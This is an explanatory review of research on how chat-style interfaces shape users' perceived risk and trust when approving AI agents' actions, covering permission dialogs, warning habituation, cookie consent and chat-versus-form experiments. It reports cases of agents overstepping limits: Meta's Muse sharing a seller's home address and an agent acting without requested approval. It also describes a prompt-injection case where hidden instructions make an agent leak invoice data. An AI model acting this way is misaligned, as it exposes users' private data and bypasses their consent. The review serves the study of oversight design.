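# How natural language interfaces change users' perception of risk in automated actions

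## What is perceived risk in an automated action, and where does language enter?

A natural language interface lets a person operate software by typing or speaking ordinary sentences instead of entering commands, filling in forms or clicking through menus. People now commonly use such interfaces to direct AI agents, systems that can act through software tools as well as produce text, to delete files, send messages and buy things. When an action might do harm, the agent often asks for permission in the same conversation where the user gave the order. This setting may make the action seem more serious or less serious, and there are reasons to suspect each.

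### Agents, tool calls and permissions

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an agent as a large language model (a model that generates text) combined with ordinary software that lets it call and execute external tools. Each operation the agent runs, such as a single command, email or payment, is a tool call. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) explains that agents use the same models as chatbots but run in a loop, so they can take further steps while the user is not looking.

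An approval prompt is a request for the user to allow or deny an action before it runs. A user who allows the action gives a permission grant, which may cover that action alone or a whole class of actions. A standing rule is a decision the user makes in advance for the software to apply to later actions.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user's answer to one approval prompt can also affect how later actions are approved. Anthropic's documentation reproduces an example prompt with a short description, "Run the test suite", and the exact command, `npm test`. The user can answer yes or no, or choose one of two other answers that approve the command and also change what happens later. One stops the program from asking again about commands that begin with `npm test`. The other switches the session to "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place.

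Consumer products work similarly. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may show a card describing the app and the proposed action, with buttons for "Deny", "Allow once" and, on some personal accounts, "Always allow". OpenAI singles out actions that can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Purchases get a stricter check. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that before one of OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, buys something, the user reviews the items, the total and the payment card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or period.

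Users can easily misread how much a permission allows. In September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed on a price, gave the buyer his home address and, when the buyer arrived, replied that Robb was there. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which retells reporting by the Guardian, adds that Robb had earlier chosen "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time", "thinking it would still send approvals to accept offers later down the line". The option let Muse answer all his Marketplace messages using any information he had entered, including his address.

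In the first days after the incident, Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, found it unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used authorisation it already had. The question is still hard to answer. Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised, and whether this was overreach depends on what a reasonable person takes "Allow Always" to mean.

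### Perceived risk, stated and revealed

Perceived risk is a person's judgement of how likely an action is to do harm and how bad the harm would be. The idea comes largely from the psychologist Paul Slovic, whose *Perception of risk* (1987) examines the judgements people make when asked to evaluate hazardous activities and technologies. Reani, He and Bao (2026) apply Slovic's approach to AI in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, measuring how risky users think it would be to follow an AI adviser's recommendation. Users have to act on advice themselves, but an agent acts once they approve a prompt, or without a prompt if a standing rule already allows the action.

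The likelihood and severity of harm can vary independently. An agent that clears a browser's cache will quite probably delete something the user would have kept, but reloading it takes only a few seconds. An agent that tidies a photo library will probably do no harm, but a rare mistake could be terrible. Users might rate both "somewhat risky" on a questionnaire. Reversibility is part of severity, because a wrongly deleted file takes a minute to restore if it is in the trash, but otherwise the user may lose a year's work.

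In *Affect, risk, and decision making* (2005), Slovic and colleagues distinguish two responses to danger: risk as feelings, which is fast and intuitive, and risk as analysis, which is deliberate and uses logic and evidence. They call reliance on feelings the "affect heuristic". A rating scale allows something like analysis, while an approval prompt that interrupts other work probably evokes a feeling, if it evokes any response. If a conversational setting mainly affects that feeling, a questionnaire filled in afterwards could miss the effect.

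Stated risk, which people report on a scale, is worth separating from revealed risk, which an observer infers from their choices. Someone can rate a deletion six out of seven for danger and still click "Allow" because they are more worried about the full disk, trust the agent, or never read the prompt. Approvals therefore reflect expected benefit, effort and trust as well as perceived risk. Ratings are less affected by these other factors, but the person giving them faces no consequences.

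Trust calibration is the degree to which a person's trust in a system matches how reliable the system is. A user trusts an agent too much if they approve every deletion without checking when it picks a wrong file one time in ten, and too little if they recheck every file when it errs once in a million. Calibration also depends on the task. An agent may be excellent at finding temporary files but poor at identifying which of them another program still needs, and a user who has watched it find files may trust it with the harder judgement too. A user can also trust the agent and still see the action as risky, just as a patient can trust a surgeon completely and think the operation dangerous.

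### Sensitivity and bias

To ask whether people approve the right things, and not only how often they approve, researchers can borrow from signal detection theory, a body of mathematics first applied to problems such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen. Treat a harmful request as the signal and a denial as the report of having seen it. The hit rate is then the share of harmful requests that a reviewer denies, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer also denies. Sensitivity is

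d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A reviewer with a d' of zero cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones at all. Bias is the reviewer's general leaning towards yes or no. A usual measure is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], which, with denial as the report, is positive for a reviewer who leans towards approving.

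Suppose a cautious reviewer denies 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. That gives a d' of 1 − (−1) = 2 and a c of 0. A more lenient reviewer denies 50% of harmful requests and 2.3% of harmless ones, which gives the same d' of 0 − (−2) = 2 but a c of 1. The two are equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but the lenient reviewer needs more evidence before denying a request. A third reviewer, who denies 3% of all requests at random, has a d' of 0. If one request in a hundred is harmful, the lenient and random reviewers both approve about 97% of requests, so nobody could tell from the approval rate which of them is reading the prompts.

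### One deletion in three forms

Imagine a laptop with an almost full disk, on which files ending in `.tmp` take up 3 gigabytes.

A user at a command line might type `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete`. The full stop stands for the current folder and everything inside it, the pattern matches names that end in `.tmp`, and `-delete` removes whatever matches. Someone who can read this notation knows exactly which rule the command applies, but not how many files it will match or what is in them. Nothing on the screen shows whether the deletion can be undone, so the user has to know already that the command bypasses the trash. The order also matters, because putting `-delete` before `-name` makes the command delete everything in the folder.

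A system dialog for the same job might read "Permanently delete 214 items (3 GB)? You can't undo this", above the buttons "Cancel" and "Delete". The user learns the number of items, their size and that the deletion is final. A designer wrote the wording in advance, and the program fills in the numbers it has counted. The dialog doesn't name the files unless it offers a list.

In a chat, the user writes that the disk is nearly full and asks for help. The agent replies that it has found some leftover temporary files and offers to clear them out, which would free about 3 gigabytes. The user answers "sure", and the agent runs the same `find` command. This user knows the benefit precisely but knows the scope only as a category the agent chose, "leftover temporary files". "Clear them out" also doesn't specify whether the files go to the trash or are permanently deleted. A chat message doesn't have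 to be this vague. The agent could have written that it would permanently delete 214 files from six folders, one of them changed that morning, and the user would then have known more than they could have learned from the command or the dialog.

None of the forms shows whether the deletion is a good idea. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) use almost the same case, "delete all .tmp files in the project directory", to argue that safety often depends on the user's project and working habits, which no list of forbidden operations can capture. In Claude Code's manual mode, Anthropic leaves the decision to the user. A standing rule that allows `find` commands in general does not cover those that delete, so this one would prompt for approval every time.

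The command line, the dialog and the chat differ in more than wording, which makes them hard to compare. The person at the command line chose the operation, while the person in the chat stated a goal and let the agent choose the operation. A dialog interrupts other work and makes the user press a button marked "Delete", whereas the "sure" that confirms an action in chat looks like any other reply. People who use command lines also tend to know more about computers. A study that compared these groups would therefore measure the effects of expertise, effort and who chose the operation along with the effect of language.

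### Instructions, descriptions and limits

Language enters an automated action through the user's instruction, the agent's description of what it is about to do, and the limits the user sets in words.

A user's instruction states a goal, but it can also be taken as permission. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the draft existed and a tag in the log marked approval as not required. A vaguer request leaves more to infer. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* advises against prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything."

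Users rely on the description when deciding whether to approve an action. The Claude Code prompt shows it beside the literal command, so a user who can read the command can check that "Run the test suite" is a fair summary of `npm test`. A user who cannot read the command has only the description, so the risk they perceive will depend on its wording and on what it leaves out.

Limits stated in words are the newest of these, at least for ordinary consumers. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, from December 2026, recommends giving a dot a few instructions before it starts work. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* suggests narrow rules such as "Ask first before sending any external email", but warns that the check on them is itself a model and should not replace explicit approval boundaries. Anthropic distinguishes permission rules, which the Claude Code program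 enforces, from instructions in a prompt, which shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the program allows. Wang and colleagues consider a limit that depends on the model's compliance "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". Robb's experience is consistent with this. Bot Mutiny relates that after the keyboard sale, he told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked friends to test it, and five of them got the address.

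### The hypothesis and its rivals

Chat framing means presenting an action and its authorisation as turns in a conversation instead of as a command, form or system dialog. The hypothesis that chat framing lowers perceived risk has some intuitive appeal. An offer to clear out old files resembles a favour from a colleague, saying "sure" in everyday conversation commits a person to very little, and the reply box looks the same whether or not the answer will destroy something.

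One rival explanation is repetition. Wang and colleagues describe how a single request to a coding agent, such as "refactor the authentication module", can trigger dozens of approval prompts, until users become "OK-button machines". If people stop attending to any signal they see often enough, the conversational format may not matter, and users would ignore an ordinary system dialog just as much if it appeared forty times a day.

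The other competing account makes the opposite prediction, that plain language raises perceived risk where it ought to be high. Most people cannot read `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete`, so a sentence saying that 214 files will be permanently lost may be the first description of the danger that they understand.

In principle, an experiment could distinguish these accounts. If chat framing makes the stakes seem lower, people given the same facts should approve both harmful and harmless requests more readily in a chat from the first request, which would be a shift in bias. If repetition is responsible, people should approve the first request equally often in every form and pay less attention as the number of requests rises. If plain language makes danger easier to recognize, people who cannot read commands should deny more of the harmful requests without denying more of the harmless ones, which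 would be a gain in sensitivity. More than one of these accounts could be true. A clear description might make people warier while the friendly setting makes them less wary, and an experiment that recorded only approval rates could then find no difference between a chat and a dialog.

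## What did earlier permission dialogs and warnings show about attention and consent?

People approved software's requests without reading them long before those requests appeared in a chat. Researchers measured this habit with phone permissions, browser warnings and cookie notices, and predictions that people will approve an agent's requests without scrutiny rest largely on those measurements. None of the studies involved a conversation, but they provide a baseline for judging whether people pay even less attention when the request comes in a chat.

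### Who reads a permission screen

In 2011, anyone installing an app from Google's Android Market saw a final page listing the permissions the app requested, such as reading contacts or sending text messages. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. Google showed the list at installation because it feared that people who saw too many prompts would start pressing OK on all of them.

Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), tested whether people noticed and understood the permissions page. They surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps, and observed another 25 in a coffee shop. The researchers hid their interest in security from the 25, who used their own phones to find and install a coupon app while thinking aloud. After each participant had passed the permissions page, the researchers asked what had been on it.

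Excluding one person who had never installed an app unaided, 4 of 24 participants (17%) looked at the permissions, ten knew that such lists existed but did not look, and ten did not know the page contained one. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked during their last installation. Three of the ten who knew about the lists but did not look said they had stopped reading them. About 90% of apps displayed permission warnings at the time, and one participant had gradually stopped worrying about apps that requested her location because so many did.

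Few people understood the permissions either. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. The large category headings probably caused some of the errors. Permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and 27 respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card, while 30 thought it let the app make calls. In the coffee shop, participants read the permissions of an app they already used and then said whether it could send text messages without their knowledge. Overall, they did no better than guessing. Of the 21 whose app could not, 11 thought it could, and of the four whose app could, three thought it couldn't.

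Five of the 25 participants could still describe a specific time they had refused an app because of the permissions it requested, but one of the five could not explain any permission correctly and another explained only two of seven. In signal detection terms, such users lean towards denial but have little sensitivity. The page did work for a minority. By another measure, a fifth of participants both knew about permissions and understood most of the ones they read.

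Felt and colleagues also suspected that exaggerated fears reduce attention. Someone who believes that every app receives dangerous powers has little reason to read any one app's permission list. If that is right, a person can approve a request carelessly even while thinking it is quite risky.

### Why some warnings stop people

Browser warnings had a reputation for being useless, mostly because of laboratory studies. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, checked this against ordinary browsing, using data that Firefox and Chrome users had agreed to share. The data covered 25.4 million warnings in spring and early summer 2013. Each warning filled the page and discouraged users from continuing, but let them do so. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through.

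| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site spreads malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site is a phishing attempt | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with the site's security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Almost all malware and phishing warnings are correct, so their ideal click-through rate is close to zero, and users turned back from at least three-quarters of them. Certificate warnings are harder to judge. A certificate confirms a website's identity, and an error can mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has set up the certificate incorrectly. The browser usually cannot distinguish these cases, and neither could Akhawe and Felt, so the click-through rate alone does not show how many users were wrong to continue.

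Chrome users bypassed certificate warnings about twice as often as Firefox users. Akhawe and Felt doubted that effort explained the difference, although Chrome required one click and Firefox three. Chrome users also bypassed malware warnings more often, even though Chrome's took two clicks and Firefox's took one. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks on a certificate warning, 84% also made the third. People may decide once whether to proceed and then make as many clicks as necessary.

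Appearance probably explains part of the gap, because Firefox's page had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. Chrome also didn't let users bypass certificate errors on some important sites. People would probably have heeded those warnings, so their absence could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

Another part of the difference may come from how often each browser showed the warning. By default, Firefox saved a user's exception and did not warn again about the same certificate, while Chrome warned at every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who leaves one site with a faulty certificate when warned, but continues to another such site nine times. She would bypass one of two warnings in Firefox and nine of ten in Chrome, although she behaved the same way in both. An "Always allow" button would distort an agent's approval statistics in the same way,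 by removing the most routine approvals from the count.

Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, using visual cues to promote the safe choice. The share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%, so changing the presentation altered the behaviour of many people who had supposedly stopped caring about warnings.

Akhawe and Felt also found signs that users are less attentive to frequent warnings. The most common certificate error in Chrome, an issuer the browser did not trust, made up 56% of certificate warnings, and users clicked through 82% of those. Expired certificates made up 18%, and users clicked through 57%. Users also clicked through the common error faster, with about half the click-throughs coming within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate. But the two errors differ in more than frequency. An expired certificate often produces a surprising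 warning because the site worked the week before, whereas a site with an untrusted issuer produces the same warning every time.

Technical skill did not reliably make users heed warnings. Linux users, who tend to know more about computers, bypassed 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, even though Linux does nothing to stop phishing. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warning, so experts are not always more careless, but these results don't support assuming that programmers will read a coding agent's prompts more carefully than other people.

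In earlier laboratory studies, between 55% and 80% of participants clicked through a Firefox certificate warning, compared with 33% in the field for a warning with slightly different wording. In one of those laboratory studies, more than 40% of participants said that the laboratory had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. Experiments that ask people to supervise an agent with invented files and money could inflate approvals for the same reasons.

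### Habituation, step by step

Habituation, a weakening response to something repeated, is among the simplest forms of learning and occurs even in single-celled organisms. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs Over Time?* (2017), by Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, explains how it applies to warnings. When a person first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it. When a warning next appears, the brain automatically compares it with the model, and if the two match, the person pays less attention. Each repetition strengthens the model and weakens the response further. If the person then doesn't see the warning for a day, the model fades a little and some attention returns. Attention also returns if the warning looks different, because it no longer matches the model.

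In 2014, Anderson, Vance and colleagues observed habituation to warnings with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen to show where the brain is active. Activity in visual areas of the brain fell sharply as people saw the same warnings again. It also fell for pictures of ordinary software, but less. Anderson and colleagues concluded that habituation results naturally from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness.

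The 2017 study scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each, including 40 different security warnings shown four times apiece, and rated how severe each warning was. The images also included new pictures each day as a comparison, to separate habituation from tiredness. Attention to the warnings dropped markedly at the second showing and kept falling through the week, though it partly recovered overnight. The average number of points where people's eyes rested fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth.

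Half of the warnings changed their appearance between showings. One version added a symbol, another had a red background, and two others jiggled or grew. People habituated more slowly to these warnings, and the advantage lasted all five days. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, had already found that people habituate less to warnings of this type, using brain scans in one experiment and mouse cursor movements in another.

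People often have good reason to look less at a familiar warning. The warnings in the scanner always had the same content, so a participant who had seen one a dozen times had nothing left to learn from it. But people may also miss new content in a familiar dialog. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which participants saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its message changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

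*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) used a longer experiment to test whether habituation leads people to accept things they should refuse. The researchers built an Android app store and told students that it belonged to somebody else. Every weekday for three weeks, the students had to install and rank three apps from it. Before each download, a warning listed the app's permissions. The researchers had told the students to reject any app with permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and had quizzed them on this list. Students who reviewed too many dangerous apps risked losing their course credit.

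The 102 students who took part for at least a week saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, far fewer than in the scanner. At the start, they rejected 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, that rate had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same and 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. In a questionnaire at the end, the students rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.03 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.97 for the harmless ones, even though many of them had been approving the forbidden ones.

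The study by Vance and colleagues is the best evidence that a few requests a day are enough to make a person less cautious, and that design can prevent much of this effect. However, they analysed only the responses to risky apps, so their analysis can't distinguish students who stopped reading from students who kept reading but became more lenient. The apps were also harmless, so students who broke the rule without consequences may have reasonably inferred that the warnings were exaggerated, rather than stopped paying attention.

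People may also carry a habit from one dialog to another. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog each. The more a version resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thinking. They used response times and visits to the help page to distinguish considered answers from automatic ones, and attributed the automatic ones to years of having to accept licence agreements before using a program. Polite wording lowered consent overall.

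The explanation about licence agreements is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how many agreements each person had seen. If the explanation is correct, it is harder to test the effect of repetition against the effect of chat framing. A person could be habituated to an agent's first approval prompt because it looks like thousands of older dialogs. The same person might read a request in a chat more carefully because it looks unfamiliar, at least for a while, or might answer it as automatically as any other message. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter would need to know what each format already reminds people of.

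### Cookie notices and consent fatigue

Consent fatigue is the tendency to agree to consent requests without reading them because they are so frequent. Cookie notices are the usual example. Cookies are small files that let a website recognise a visitor, and privacy laws in Europe and elsewhere have led sites to ask permission before using them for tracking.

Researchers can test consent notices on an unusually large scale. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports a four-month test in which 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website saw notices that differed in position, number of choices and emphasis on particular options. But a study of one website cannot show how seeing notices on nearly every site affects people.

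For *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) recruited American users to install a browser extension and followed them across thousands of sites. When someone visited a new site, the extension displayed one of six consent banners, chosen at random. It also carried out the user's decision wherever it could, so the choices had consequences. Participants first visited sites the researchers had picked, then browsed as usual for a week.

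With a neutral banner, participants accepted all cookies in 61% of their choices during ordinary browsing. Hiding the "reject all" button behind a settings menu reduced rejections by 9.4% in ordinary browsing and by 17.8% on the assigned sites. Moving "accept all" to the top raised acceptance by at most 3.8%, and greying out the other buttons raised it by less than 2%. Varying the designs also raised the share of participants who chose differently on different sites, from 30.8% with the neutral banner to 68.9%.

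The extra click mattered for cookie banners, although extra clicks seemed to make little difference to browser warnings. A person who wants to get past a malware warning has a strong reason to search for the way through, but someone glancing at a cookie banner may not know that a "reject" option exists or care enough to look for it. Agents' prompts also vary in how much the user cares about the choice, from a trivial file edit to a payment.

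Closing the cookie banner without choosing was the second most common response in ordinary browsing. Just over half of participants (52.2%) believed that closing it rejected cookies, but most American sites treat it as acceptance. These participants misunderstood what they were authorising, much as Robb did when he gave Muse "Allow Always" permission, and were not necessarily indifferent to tracking.

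Farronato and colleagues also tested for fatigue. During the week of ordinary browsing, half the participants could see a banner as often as every ten minutes, and the other half at most once an hour. The difference had no significant effect on what they chose. This is evidence against the claim that more requests lead to more consent, but it doesn't rule out consent fatigue. The participants had already seen cookie banners for years, so they may have been fatigued from the start, and even the group with fewer banners continued to see them. People can also stop reading banners but keep pressing the same button, which a count of choices would not reveal.

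The loss of time is clearer. Participants spent an average of 7.34 seconds on each neutral banner. Farronato and colleagues estimate that if every site displayed one, the lost time would be worth about $4 per person per week. They also calculate that a single browser setting would leave people considerably better off than even the best banner, including people who would prefer different choices on different sites.

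### What agents' prompts inherit and what they add

An agent's approval prompt has many of the features that made people ignore older dialogs. The same box appears repeatedly, most requests are harmless, and clicking approve lets the work continue. Prompts may contain technical terms the user does not understand. Some offer to remember the answer, as Firefox did with certificate exceptions. Firefox ticked that option by default, and users unticked it 21.3% of the times they opened the dialog, so a fair number noticed that the exception would be permanent.

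Agents can also mistake inattention for a preference. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission decisions and surveyed another 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may be tired of answering. In the app store experiment, for example, a program that learned from the students' approvals would have inferred by the third week that many of them did not mind having their photos deleted.

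The app store experiment suggests that changing the text of a permission dialog does not keep people attentive if the design stays the same. In the fixed-design version, the list of permissions differed from one app to the next, but rejections of risky apps still fell to 55%. People may likewise become habituated to an agent's confirmation box, even though the command in it keeps changing.

One difference between app permissions and agent approvals is who chooses the action. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions, and an app's developer declared in advance which ones it needed. Google could write a description of each and, in principle, test whether people understood it. As Salerno and colleagues point out, a coding agent may select its commands while the task unfolds. Designers can't test descriptions of commands that the agent hasn't written yet. The person approving a command has to judge both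 what it will do and whether it belongs to the task they delegated.

The timing also differs. Android's list appeared before people had used the app, so they had no context for it. A browser warning interrupts the user's own task, and the user knows which page they wanted and why. An agent's prompt interrupts the agent's work, possibly after many steps that the user did not watch, so the user may have to reconstruct the context before the request makes sense.

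Sometimes a permission request does not contain the information the user needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. A red background or a jiggling window might persuade more people to read the prompt, but it would not tell them that the file contains the full invoice rows.

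## Do people trust a chat interface more than a form or a dashboard?

Some researchers have changed the medium itself, not just the look of a dialog, by giving people the same task and information through a chat or through a form, web page or dashboard. These experiments come closest to testing chat framing directly. Most measure trust in a system or willingness to follow its advice, and none of those comparing a chat with a graphical interface measure how risky an action seemed to people.

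### Where chat comes out ahead

Gupta, Basu and colleagues (2022), in *To Trust or Not To Trust*, recruited 240 people online to look for student housing in the Dutch city of Delft. Each person searched twice on behalf of an imaginary student, and only one house in the database met all of that student's requirements. Half of the participants entered the requirements on a web page, and the others gave them to a chatbot by typing or by clicking suggested replies. The system then recommended a house, which participants could submit straight away or check against the full list. For half of each group, it recommended the right house if they had entered the requirements correctly, and for the rest it picked a wrong house at random.

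After each search, participants answered 26 questions on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged the answers into a trust score. The results cover the 228 people who completed both searches properly.

| | Chat, accurate | Chat, inaccurate | Web page, accurate | Web page, inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score (out of 5) | 3.87 | 3.45 | 2.35 | 2.37 |
| Searches in which the person viewed the full list | 38% | 65% | 72% | 86% |
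| Searches that ended with the right house | 65% | 42% | 63% | 53% |

People trusted the chat more than the web page, by about 2.5 standard deviations when the system was accurate and 1.5 when it was not. Differences that large are unusual in psychology, and people may simply have disliked this particular page. They rated their satisfaction with it at about 2.2 out of 5, and they trusted it no more when it found the right house than when it picked a wrong one. The trust score also measured more than trust. Gupta and colleagues calculated it from eight groups of questions and used six of them, including those on ease of use, to calculate satisfaction as well, so someone who merely found the page tiresome would have given it a lower trust score.

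People's behavior is more informative. Chat users viewed the full list in 51% of searches, compared with 79% for web page users. Viewing it less often did not hurt their results when the system was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, they ended up with the right house less often (42% of searches, compared with 53%). With just over a hundred searches in each group, that gap could be due to chance.

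Suppose that people open the full list when they doubt a recommendation. The hit rate is then the share of wrong recommendations that they doubted, and the false alarm rate is the share of right ones that they doubted. That gives a d' of 0.69 for the chat and 0.50 for the web page, so chat users were at least as good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Their c was about zero, compared with −0.83 for the web page, which means they needed more reason to check, as one would expect if chat makes people less wary. But people also open a list out of curiosity, or because they dislike the page they are on, so the calculation is only suggestive.

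Hildebrand and Bergner (2020) made a cleaner comparison in *Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust*. A robo-advisor is software that asks about a person's finances and attitude to risk, then recommends an investment portfolio and can manage it. In the first of four experiments, 307 private investors answered the same questions in the same order, in one of three versions: a static form, a plain chat, or a chat that added emoticons and remarks such as "Great, thanks!". Affective trust, the emotional side of trust, averaged 3.27 on a seven-point scale for the form, 3.90 for the plain chat and 4.37 for the friendly one. People who used either chat also rated the company behind the software as caring more about their welfare than people who used the form did.

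The plain chat differed from the form only in presenting the questions as a conversation, so the format alone appears to have raised trust. However, one of the statements participants rated to measure trust was that the system "displayed a warm and caring attitude toward me". A form is bound to score badly on that, and a person can find a chat warm without thinking its advice is any sounder.

### Accepting the wrong advice

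In their third experiment, Hildebrand and Bergner tested whether investors would accept a portfolio that was wrong for them. After 154 investors had answered the usual questions, the robo-advisor recommended the opposite of what their answers called for. Cautious investors got an aggressive portfolio with a large share of stocks, and risk-tolerant investors got one designed to preserve their capital. Of those who used the chat, 73.4% accepted the portfolio, compared with 40.0% of those who used the form. The gap was about as large among cautious investors (71.2% and 38.0%) as among the others (80.0% and 44.0%).

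This is a large effect on an important choice, and it led cautious investors to accept more risk than they had said they wanted. But nobody in the experiment received a suitable portfolio, so we cannot tell whether the chat made people more willing to accept any portfolio (a change in bias) or worse at noticing an unsuitable one (a loss of sensitivity). A higher acceptance rate for suitable portfolios among chat users would point to the first explanation, and an equal rate to the second.

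Warning chat users about a possible conflict of interest did little to stop them from following the robo-advisor's advice. In the fourth experiment, 259 investors learned that a good portfolio would have about 30% of its money in actively managed funds, which charge higher fees. The robo-advisor then recommended going above that share to beat the market. Form users chose an average of 33.0%, and chat users 44.0%. Some participants first saw a prominent notice that the software might be "specifically programmed to act in the interest of the company". Chat users who saw it chose an average of 39.7%, which was not significantly lower.

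All the chats in the second, third and fourth experiments included the friendly remarks. The plain chat raised affective trust in one experiment, but Hildebrand and Bergner did not test whether it changes what people do. The emoticons and the "Great, thanks!" could therefore explain some or all of the effect on the investors' choices.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) did record good and bad advice separately. The researchers asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore the reasons for it through a dashboard or one of three chats. Two of the chats were scripted, with buttons and menus for choosing questions, and one of these also prompted people to compare the AI's reasons with their own. The third used the language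 model GPT-4 and let people type whatever they liked.

The researchers then looked at cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The table leaves out the chat with the extra prompts, whose results were close to the dashboard's.

| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
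| Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |

Explanations in any form made people more likely to give up a correct answer. People using the GPT-4 chat did so significantly more often than those using the dashboard, but they were no more willing to accept good advice. The chat therefore seems to have made people worse at telling good advice from bad, the reverse of the pattern in the housing study. If it had only made them more inclined to agree with the AI, they would have accepted more good advice too. He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. The GPT-4 group were also the worst at identifying which details of an application had most influenced the AI.

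None of this appeared in the questionnaire ratings of trust. Although He and colleagues write in their abstract that the chat increased trust, they found no significant difference between any of the chats and the dashboard, and the GPT-4 group's ratings were slightly lower than the dashboard group's.

The scripted chat did not differ significantly from the dashboard on any of these measures either, so a conversational layout alone may do little in this kind of task. The harm appeared with fluent, flexible text from a language model, GPT-4. This finding is more tentative than the others because He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up that was not in the plan they registered before collecting data.

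### Easier to use, but not more trusted

The newest of these comparisons, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), studied 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries who make decisions of this kind at work. Each manager used either a dashboard or a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, and both tools drew on the same data from a simulated factory. The managers completed three tasks of increasing difficulty, starting with finding the day with the lowest consumption, and after each task they rated how demanding it had been.

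The managers found the chatbot less demanding, but this advantage shrank by more than half between the easiest task and the hardest. On the easiest task, they also finished sooner with the chatbot (81 seconds on average, compared with 118 with the dashboard) and scored higher (93%, compared with 86%). On the hardest task, they took 380 seconds with the chatbot and 339 with the dashboard, and scored 47% and 50%, differences small enough to be due to chance. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice may have helped the dashboard users catch up. Some of the chatbot's speed also came from users pasting in text from the task instructions, which 29 of them did at least once.

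After each task, the managers rated how likely they would be to act or make a further decision "based solely on the information" from the tool they had used. The chatbot was easier to use, but the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly (p = .438). This doesn't show that they trusted the two tools equally. When the question added that they could first verify the information with another analytical tool, the chatbot's users were more willing to rely on it than the other group was on its tool (p = .009). No such difference appeared when the question offered a colleague's second opinion instead. Figliè and colleagues wrote these questions for the study and had not validated them, so they treat the answers as exploratory.

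The study also found slight evidence that plain language helps people who cannot read a more technical format. Among managers who rated their own data skills as low, those with the chatbot scored 12 percentage points higher than those with the dashboard. More confident managers did about equally well with either. But the researchers' planned comparison between the most and least confident managers was not significant.

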